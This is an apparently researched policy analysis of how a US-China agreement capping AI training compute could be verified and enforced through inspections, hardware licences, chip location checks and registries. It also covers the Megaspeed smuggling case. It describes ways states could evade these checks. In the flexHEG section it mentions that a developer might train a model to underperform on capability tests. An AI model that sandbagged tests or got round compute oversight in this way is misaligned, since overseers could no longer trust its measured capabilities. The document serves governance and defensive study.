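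The number 16 follows from the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. An undeclared cluster of legal size could therefore do work that should have been approved, but it would be too slow to be practical for work that the agreement bans. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips but would struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

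Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines to another member, because the buyer might build up its own chip industry and then leave the agreement. The Council could also limit yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling.

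None of this would make cutting off new chips much of a threat, because a government that expelled the inspectors would keep the chips already on its soil. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using AI. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories instead, a cheating state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Declaring the sites would still let everyone know where the chips were and make them easier to disable. The data centers would therefore be hostages even while they stayed at home, like the populations in Schelling's account of nuclear deterrence.

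### The origin of the inspection plan

The plan for checking what happens inside a data center goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, and has three parts. Chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The company keeps a record of the whole training run, including its data and settings, so that inspectors can test whether the recorded run would produce those snapshots. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can train on chips the inspectors don't know about.

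Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If one chip in a thousand took part in an illegal run and kept a snapshot of it, a random sample of 2,300 chips would have a 90% chance of including at least one. Shavit estimated that if there were ten million AI chips, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere in the world within a month. That would take 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

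The task has since grown. The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the number of chips and falls in proportion to the size of the training run inspectors want to catch. There are now about 20 million AI chips, and the draft's limit is a tenth of the size Shavit considered, so the same method would need roughly 4,600 inspectors. At $200,000 each, they would cost less than $1 billion a year, much less than companies spend on data centers. The harder problem would be finding thousands of qualified people whom both governments trust.

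### One training run, from approval to final test

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in much more detail how the checks could fit together. Suppose, for example, that a Chinese company wants to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, half the legal maximum, on 1,000 H100s at a declared site. If the chips average 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the run will take about 15 days, or 351,000 chip-hours.

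To get a training run approved, the company submits its training code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors from both countries must be at the site, and they check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Training can't start until both countries' inspectors have agreed in writing. They also compare the chips with the register, and cameras show whether anyone later moves or opens a server.

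Devices on the cables between servers would record a random sample of the network traffic. With current methods, training a model moves much more data between chips than running one does, so traffic that doesn't fit the declared work would be suspicious. Baker and colleagues warn that a device able to capture all the data the chips exchange would require redesigned hardware. Simpler devices would capture only part of it.

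Power meters show how long the chips are active, and inspectors compare this with the time that the declared work should need. To calculate that time, they have to estimate how efficiently the company uses its chips. If it secretly reaches 50% of peak speed and reports 40%, it can finish the declared run early and use the remaining time for something else. In this example it would gain 1.25 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, an eighth of the legal maximum for a single run. After eight such runs, or about four months, it could have trained a secret model of the maximum size. If inspectors instead assumed that every company reaches 50%, an honest company that manages only 40% would appear to be hiding something.

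**Repeating a sample.** The company saves a copy of the model every six hours, which divides the run into about 60 segments. Inspectors choose six at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result nearly matches the copy saved at the end. The two will rarely match exactly because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. This test would have about a 50% chance of catching the company if it had faked six of the 60 segments, and about a 99% chance if it had faked 30. Repeating six segments takes a tenth of the original computation, or 100 H100s for 15 days.

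A company might pass this test with a false record by joining records of different runs, or by writing code that copies in a finished answer where the training should be. As defences, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors require a random starting point and a random order for the data, and check that the model performs best on the data it was most recently trained on. Researchers have tested these defences only a little, and someone may find a way around them.

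The Technical Body can test the finished model for dangerous abilities, and can pause a training run midway if a saved copy of the model looks worrying. The company keeps the weights.

Whistleblowers are a further check. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, any of whom could have reported a violation. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from reprisals, but they would probably be a more effective check in the United States, where they could also turn to courts and newspapers, than in China.

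Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but that cheats could probably get around the technical checks until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblowers, interviews and spying could be used now, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. The Scher draft was also written for an easier problem than the present one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have since taken over a substantial part of AI research, so inspectors would now also have to monitor what finished models are working on.

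### Protecting secrets

Inspection this extensive raises Coe and Vaynman's problem that a state may learn too much about its rival. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in a summary of their work, describes the ideal as showing one side that the other is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

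One way to get closer to this is to repeat the sampled work on a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies the chips and makes sure nobody tampers with them. The inspected side controls everything that leaves the building, which might be only a "yes" or "no". Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that tools of this kind could make agreements credible without exposing secrets.

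The Scher draft is more intrusive. Staff of the Technical Body could examine all the code and data for a declared run under supervision, and the Body could not withhold from Washington or Beijing anything it received. The list of approved methods limits what this could expose, because a run that uses only familiar methods has few technical secrets. Military and intelligence data centers are a bigger problem. The draft allows lighter inspection there, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Governments would insist on this, but they could also cheat most easily at these sites.

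### Who judges a breach

Researchers have paid more attention to catching violators than to punishing them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left enforcement for future work. Scher and colleagues do propose an enforcement procedure, summarised below for a case in which the United States or China is the suspect.

| Step | Who decides | Can the suspect block it? |
|---|---|---|
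| Demand an explanation within five days | Any member | No |
| Refuse to approve a training run | Either power's inspectors | No |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both powers | Yes |
| Declare a breach, take away chips or call for joint sanctions | Both powers | Yes |
| Impose its own sanctions | Any member | No |
| Sabotage or attack the project | Any member with credible evidence, as a last resort | No |
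| Judge afterwards whether the attack was justified | Both powers | The attacker can |

The draft does not discuss what happens when a Council member is accused, but its general rule is that the Council acts only by consensus. The Council therefore can't punish the United States or China without that country's consent. Baruch tried to remove this kind of veto in 1946. Scher and colleagues keep it, and allow each state to act alone when the Council is deadlocked.

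Each power's veto is useful as long as doing nothing is safe. For example, a Chinese training run can't start unless the American inspectors sign off. But when Washington suspects a secret data center, doing nothing helps the cheater. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections of suspected sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Their draft instead requires both powers to agree, so either can block an inspection. Even the convention's stronger procedure may be hard to use, since no member requested such an inspection in its first 25 years.

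Countries outside the agreement would be treated much more harshly. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and could attack a project to build superintelligence there. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under the United Nations Charter. Many governments would reject that argument, because the Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The United States and China could enforce the rules against smaller countries but not against each other. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines.

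### Automatic penalties

A penalty that takes effect without a vote would avoid the deadlock. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had one. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. Russia and China objected, but the sanctions returned in September.

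The same idea could work for chips. Deliveries to both powers might continue only if both renewed their approval every three months, so a suspicious government could stop them by declining to sign. But either government could use the procedure for leverage in a tariff dispute, as both have used export controls since 2022. Tying the penalty to a technical event, such as a day-long camera outage, would make this harder.

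False alarms are the main argument for keeping a vote. Suppose inspectors test 500 honest sites every month and 1% of the tests wrongly indicate cheating. That would produce 60 false accusations a year, probably many more than there would be real violations. If each one stopped a country's chip deliveries, the agreement would not last long.

A sensible compromise is to make small penalties automatic and require a decision for large ones. Baker and colleagues list responses to unclear evidence in order of severity, from asking for clarification and investigating further to temporarily shutting down some clusters and imposing partial penalties. The early steps could follow automatically. The draft already has a similar rule that chips must stay switched off if inspectors cannot adequately monitor them, although either power could veto the Technical Body's decision. Small automatic penalties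 are believable, like Schelling's small cuts in aid, but they would not stop a government that had decided to race and no longer cared about the agreement.

### Sabotage without an agreement

States could also threaten each other's AI projects without signing anything. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can already do this. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence. They expect that if one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centers.

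Sabotage fills the biggest gap in a cut-off because it can stop chips that are already installed. In the racing test, it could shorten the time a cheating state benefits from its lead from years to weeks. It also needs no vote and no consent from the target. The threat of a covert attack that ruins a few weeks of training is fairly believable, since the attacker can deny it and the victim may prefer not to admit it.

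A government that bombed a data center in China or the United States would be attacking a nuclear power, perhaps over a project it had misunderstood. Supporters of sabotage can cite Stuxnet, the computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Misunderstanding is likely without inspectors, because from outside, a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one running a shopping service. A government that waits for proof may be too late, so it has a reason to strike on weak evidence, and its rival has a reason to hit back quickly or even strike first. This is the first-strike advantage that shrinks the room for a settlement in Fearon's model. The threat of attack also encourages both sides to bury and scatter their data centers, which would make a later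 agreement harder to check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centers far from cities and making clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack. These steps would reduce deaths and mistakes, but the two governments would still have to agree, at least tacitly, on what counts as a dangerous project.

The Scher draft contains the same threat but adds inspectors, so a government would have better evidence before it acted. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. That promise is worth very little, because a country would decide whether to keep it only after being attacked. If the agreement prevents war, it will be mainly because each side can see that there is nothing to attack.

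### Whether racing defeats itself

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is ready to sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong political will. That will could come from Katzke and Futerman's argument that the race is self-defeating because the leader risks both an attack and a loss of control.

The argument for a halt depends on how likely a government thinks it is that its rival will attack the project or that it will lose control of the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington sees a 60% chance of finishing first, a 25% chance that China wrecks the project before then, and a 20% chance of losing control of the result. Its chance of ending up with a superintelligence that it controls is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 36%. If it values that outcome at 100, a reliable halt at 50 and everything else at 0, it should prefer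 the halt. If it thinks the two dangers are only 5% each, its chance of success rises to 54% and it should race. The argument therefore won't persuade a government that trusts its engineers to keep control and doubts that its rival would attack.

The halt also has to be reliable. With the more pessimistic numbers, Washington should accept it only if the chance that China cheats and gets superintelligence first is below 28%, because a halt worth 50 with a 28% risk of disaster is worth only 36. Inspection therefore has to be good, though, as Katzke and Futerman say, it does not need to be perfect.

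Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that governments that understand the danger of superintelligence will also understand its military value. He thought that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting for arms control to be stable during a close race. The Scher draft is vulnerable to this objection because it leaves so many working chips in each country. Scher and colleagues mention stronger versions, in which each power could permanently shut off the other's chips or the chips would be kept in third countries. These versions would be safer, but it would be even harder to persuade governments to accept them.

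Others doubt that China in particular would comply. They can cite Xi's 2015 statement that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it later installed missiles. That is a fair reason not to rely on China's word, but the draft relies on inspection, and China has accepted international inspections of its chemical industry since the 1990s. Chinese officials also doubt the United States, because it left the Iran deal in 2018 and has changed its chip rules almost every year since 2022.

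The United States may be harder to persuade than China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, while China would give up a race in which it is behind. American officials have also ruled out steps towards global governance of AI.

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with declarations and information-sharing, then moving to notices of large training runs, and only later to limits. In autumn 2026 the two governments agreed on an incident channel and a promise on military decisions, which resemble the early steps. Advance notice of large runs would be a much better sign of progress, because each side would have to reveal something the other could check.

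### What the limit would leave to the armed forces

A limit on large training runs would do little to restrain ordinary military AI. The draft has no rule against AI weapons. Armed forces could keep using every model that existed when the agreement began and adapt those models to military work with up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training. Systems for specialised tasks could also get exemptions from the limits.

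Many weapons need far less computing than that. Suppose an army trains a model to recognise vehicles from a drone, using 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s could train it in about 18 hours, without a declared site or anyone's approval. Shavit acknowledges that monitoring large clusters can't prevent such training, and gives vision models for terrorist drones as an example. Stopping it would require watching people's personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable.

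The limit would matter more for military uses that depend on the most capable general models, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software or planning a campaign. Progress there would slow sharply, although both sides would keep the considerable abilities their models already have. This may make the agreement easier to accept, because neither military would have to give up any weapon it has. But an arms race in drones, missiles and automated targeting could continue at full speed without either government violating the agreement.

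## Chips that check and enforce the terms of an agreement

Under the Scher draft, a government that expelled the inspectors could keep using every chip in the country. One answer is to build chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving their use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that could do this, called flexHEGs.

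### From a proposed training run to permission or refusal

In a flexHEG, a small second chip called the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data center, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips and their memory. The rules are software on the guarantee processor, and whoever holds the right digital keys can update them. (A key lets its holder sign a message in a way that others can check but not forge.)

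Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on 1,000 of these chips, under the Scher draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. The check could go like this:

1. The company submits its training program, along with an approval that the authorities have signed for this run.
2. The guarantee processors identify each other by their keys and encrypt the traffic between the 1,000 chips, so that nobody can secretly add an outside chip.
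3. Each processor checks the signatures, the declared size of the run and its own operating licence. If anything is missing or out of date, it blocks the AI chip.
4. During training, the processors count arithmetic operations and pool their counts. If the total passes the approved amount, they halt the run.
5. The processors sign the final count and store it with the model. Any further training starts from that count, so the company can't split one illegal run into several legal ones.

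Inspectors would get a signed statement that the model used less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, without seeing the code, the data or the exact count. This comes close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal of an inspection that reveals only breaches.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest limits on what a model can do. The chips could test the model periodically during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. But a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

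The processors could also encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on specified chips. A leading country could then let a rival use its best model on the rival's own chips. The rival could not copy or alter the model, but its use would be private and the leading country could not cut it off. This would ease O'Keefe's worry that a member of Chips for Peace might leave with the weights, although a member that left could still use the model.

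### Licences that expire

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could require a signed update, for example every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrived. A government could defeat a remote off switch by disconnecting its data centers from the internet, but chips that needed regular updates would still stop working when the next one failed to arrive.

Chip licences that expire remove much of the stockpile problem in the racing test. With the test's original numbers, a state whose installed chips stay useful for more than 24 months after a cut-off never suffers a shortage, so it loses nothing by racing. If the chips need a new licence every three months, the stockpile lasts at most three months after a cut-off. The state then gains 4 a month for 9 months, or 36, and loses 3 a month for 21 months, or 63, so racing leaves it with a net loss of 27.

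An expiring licence would create joint control only if the chips required keys from more than one government. If Nvidia or the US government held the only key, the licence would just give Washington more power over other countries' chips.

### Two signatures or three

Suppose the United States, China and Switzerland each hold one key. The chips could accept an update with any two signatures or require all three.

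| Situation | Two signatures needed | Three signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States wants a looser rule | No change | No change |
| The United States and Switzerland want a stricter rule, but China objects | The rule changes on everyone's chips | China blocks it |
| China refuses to renew the licences | The other two renew them | All chips stop when the licences run out |
| The United States and China both refuse | All chips stop | All chips stop |
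| Switzerland loses its key | The other two carry on | Nobody can renew a licence or change a rule |

If two signatures are enough, Switzerland decides whenever the great powers disagree, so both would put pressure on it. Neither power is likely to accept being outvoted on how it may use its own computers. Requiring three signatures avoids this but lets any member threaten to shut everything down, even over a tariff dispute.

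Accidents are another reason not to require unanimous renewals. If each of three governments has an independent 1% chance of missing a quarterly deadline, requiring all three signatures gives about an 11% chance of an unintended shutdown each year. Requiring only two reduces that to about 0.1%.

The members could require different numbers of signatures for different decisions, such as three to change a rule and two to renew licences under existing rules. They could also issue a separate licence for each country's chips. If Washington suspected China of cheating, it could then try to stop the Chinese chips without stopping its own. China would sign its own renewal and need one more signature, so Washington would have to persuade Switzerland not to sign.

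A deadlock does not have to shut down every chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, include a fallback set of baseline rules, which they compare to a bill of rights. Chips with lapsed licences might still work in groups of up to 16, for example, which would keep many hospitals and small businesses running while stopping large training runs. Like Schelling's small cuts in aid, a partial shutdown would be a more believable threat than a total one. Governments could also shorten the licence period as suspicion grew.

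### Finding a chip by the speed of light

An agreement also needs a way to check that chips are where their owners say they are. Most proposals favour a method in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore covers at most 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route.

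Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a company in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there gets a reply from them within 10 milliseconds. The chips can't be in mainland China or on Hainan, the large Chinese island to its south. Hainan is the nearer of the two, at almost 1,900 km away, and a reply from there would take more than 12 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. Satellite navigation would be less reliable, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get into data centers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

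A slow reply proves very little, because the network may be busy. A chip that doesn't reply may be stolen, broken or switched off. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that the method is weak while chips are in transit or storage. They think regulators could introduce it within about a year and use it to decide where to send inspectors.

The check also assumes the reply comes from the right chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the chip's key, which would let another device answer in its place. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

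Inspectors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only location-verification system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University, recommends adding physical inspections and calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". Either approach would cost a tiny fraction of the price of the chips.

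These systems check whether exported chips have reached the wrong country. To check that a chip was still at a declared site, the parties would need a landmark server at or very near the site. The United States and China would probably each want to run their own server, since one with a false clock could make a distant chip look close.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced optional location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It uses signal delays and other data from servers and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the world's AI chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas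 AI chips* (2026) reports that the results will support BIS audits.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported American chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. Support had grown after senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's newly reinstated chief executive, about chip smuggling to China.

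Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main terms of the committee's version of the Act. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a way of checking that exported chips had not gone to forbidden destinations. The department could choose location signals or settle for periodic inspections. If the Act passes in December 2026 with these terms, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might take until the end of 2030, and the department could decide not to require them. Rehman objects that periodic inspections give owners time to hide things, and argues that inspectors should come unannounced.

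The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds supports his account.

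The Act is about finding smuggled chips, not disabling them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says it forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring one. Either way, the Act gives foreign governments no say. It could still help a later agreement, because companies would get practice at checking chips' locations and the Commerce Department could keep a record of where each exported chip is. Rehman notes that the record is optional and thinks it should be compulsory, since treaty inspectors could use it.

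The AI Overwatch Act, a companion measure in the same defence bill, would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. That would make joint licensing harder to start, since a licence can restrain only a government that has the licensed chips.

### What exists and what needs new chips

Location checks are much closer to use than the rest of a flexHEG. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of twenty ways to monitor or control chips, from available now to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and basic power monitoring are already available. Software can recognise AI training from its use of power, processors and networks with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested this against customers who try to hide their training. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most, such as a reliable operation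 counter on the chip, are the least developed.

Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) can access them. A government therefore could not rely on them in a rival's data center. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four ways to add stronger controls.

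| Method | Can it use chips already installed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the servers' ordinary processors | Yes | Relies on the security hardware already there |
| New firmware | Yes, with the manufacturers' help | The same, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| Added hardware, such as a new network card | Yes | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| Guarantee processor built into new chips | No | Takes years to design and deploy |

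An expiring licence might be possible quite soon. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware could make existing chips require occasional authorisation from a manufacturer or regulator. But it would not be secure enough for two governments that expect each other to cheat.

For the built-in version, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. Ansari cites 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. On these estimates, if manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would replace the older ones between the second half of 2030 and the end of 2034.

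These estimates assume that the world keeps buying chips quickly, which an agreement might prevent. If total computing power doubles every year and every new chip has a guarantee processor, the older chips provide only an eighth of the total after three years. If total computing power grows by 10% a year, they still provide three quarters. So the more an agreement restricts new chips, the longer the old ones provide a large share of computing power, and the more the parties would need added hardware or inspectors.

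Cost is a smaller obstacle. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept an extra 1–2% in cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation demanded it and 20% with strong political support. Ansari describes one design that spreads 10,000 small licence-checking circuits across the chip. Each would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

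### Why China would distrust the chips

Chinese regulators claimed to fear that the H20 contained hidden controls for location tracking and remote shutdown, according to a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia says its chips have no backdoors or kill switches. Under joint control, China would accept chips with an off switch, so it would need to be sure that nobody could use the switch without the agreed signatures. Aarne and Petrie mention a precedent for this worry, the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

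Publishing the design would help because Chinese engineers could study it themselves. The guarantee processor could build on existing open projects such as OpenTitan, a design for security chips. But experts can miss a subtle flaw, especially in a physical enclosure, which is harder to analyse than software. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that governments that are suspicious enough might design the hardware together and make each other justify every choice.

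An open design doesn't guarantee that the factory follows it. Both sides could station staff and cameras in the plants, and take one finished device in every thousand for detailed testing. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the testing would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 3,000 altered devices the chance rises to 95%, but with 100 it is only about 10%. Sampling is therefore better at preventing a large secret training run than the theft of a model, which might take only one compromised device.

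The two sides could also each supply a guarantee processor for every AI chip, and the chip would lock unless both processors gave the same output. China could then be sure that a secret American command could not approve a forbidden run, because the Chinese processor's output would differ. This would not address China's fear of a remote shutdown, since a hidden fault in the American processor could still lock the chip. Paired processors would therefore work best alongside joint inspection of both designs. Chinese plants could probably make the Chinese processors, because a guarantee processor can be far simpler than an AI chip.

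Aarne and Petrie suggest another arrangement, in which each side makes the enclosures that protect the other's chips. The maker then wants the enclosures to be as strong as possible. They advise against doing the same with guarantee processors, because the maker might be able to restrict its rival's chips through a deliberate flaw in the licensing system.

### When the owner tries to break in

The owner of a flexHEG has the device in its own building and can spend years trying to get around the controls, for example by extracting the keys, changing the software or separating the AI chip from the guarantee processor. Urenco's black box rule faces a similar problem, but France and the United States had little reason to open the centrifuges, while a government that wanted to race would have a strong reason to open its chips.

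Ansari argues that protection should be tamper-evident but doesn't have to be perfect. Inspectors would be able to see afterwards that someone had broken into a chip, much as IAEA inspectors can with seals. That would deter a government that wanted to cheat in secret while staying in the agreement. But it would not stop a government that had thrown the inspectors out, because nobody would be there to check for tampering.

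For the restrictions to hold after a country openly breaks the agreement, the device has to make itself unusable when someone tampers with it. Petrie and colleagues suggest it could wipe its keys and blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip. The designers would have to make false alarms very rare, since each one would ruin a chip worth about $30,000.

An enclosure that experts can eventually defeat may still be good enough if they have to defeat each one separately. At half their peak 8-bit speed, about 3,200 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. If a laboratory needed a week to open each chip without destroying it, ten laboratories would take about six years to free that many. A software flaw that worked on every chip would be far more dangerous, because a state could free all its chips at once. The makers could fix such a flaw with an update, but if each update needed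 three signatures, a government already using the flaw could refuse to sign.

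## Chips outside the agreement: how many there are, who could find them and how long they last

Inspectors and licensed chips can restrain only the computing power that the parties know about. Epoch AI estimates from the main chip designers' sales that there are about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies and attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, which left 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centers holding only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

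### A count that is already out of date

The 20.2 million figure almost certainly counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in which 1 million H100-equivalents are about 5% of the total, so the total is about 20 million H100-equivalents.

The ownership data also stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, which means companies added about 13 million H100-equivalents. Additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, companies would add some 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to more than 50 million. This seems plausible, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

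The choice of unit matters to inspectors because Nvidia will reach those 23 million H100-equivalents with 5.9 million chips, each equivalent to nearly four H100s on average. An inspector who overlooked 25,000 of these chips would miss almost 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Checking the records of five American companies could bring most of the world's AI chips under an agreement, but covering the rest would take far more work. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

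### Registries and export checks

A chip registry would list every chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report each sale or move. New chips would be fairly easy to register because few factories make them. For older chips, inspectors would have to compare what owners declare with manufacturers' and shippers' records.

American export enforcement already uses some of these checks. An auditor can pick a random sample of exported chips and follow each one through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because a smuggler can forge documents or hide behind a chain of companies. Nvidia's chips often pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers. Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knew the chips were going somewhere forbidden or ignored warning signs that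 they were.

Visiting the data center works better, but inspectors need to know what should be there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licences and export filings show how much a company has received over the years, not what it has on site today, and that the general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to return particular chips. An owner could show a visitor a dummy server, but a laboratory would soon notice that a returned chip was fake.

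### The Megaspeed case

The investigation of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows how such records can fail. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped move chips to China.

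The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), it asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Federal agents inspected Megaspeed the following month, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. Even so, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 more of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. Nvidia says the ban is still in force and that Commerce has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements. A manufacturer's ban may not stop sales by resellers or deliveries already under way.

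Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. An inspector relying on that count could find every chip it included and still miss 50,000. In November 2025 Nvidia said its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but did not say how many chips were there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment.

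Megaspeed denies smuggling. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes its statement that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and found no evidence of a violation. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The department's public statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The missing chips may have been in warehouses all along. But if the United States can't settle whether they were smuggled after two years, with help from the manufacturer and access to the sites, it would struggle to check China's declarations under a treaty.

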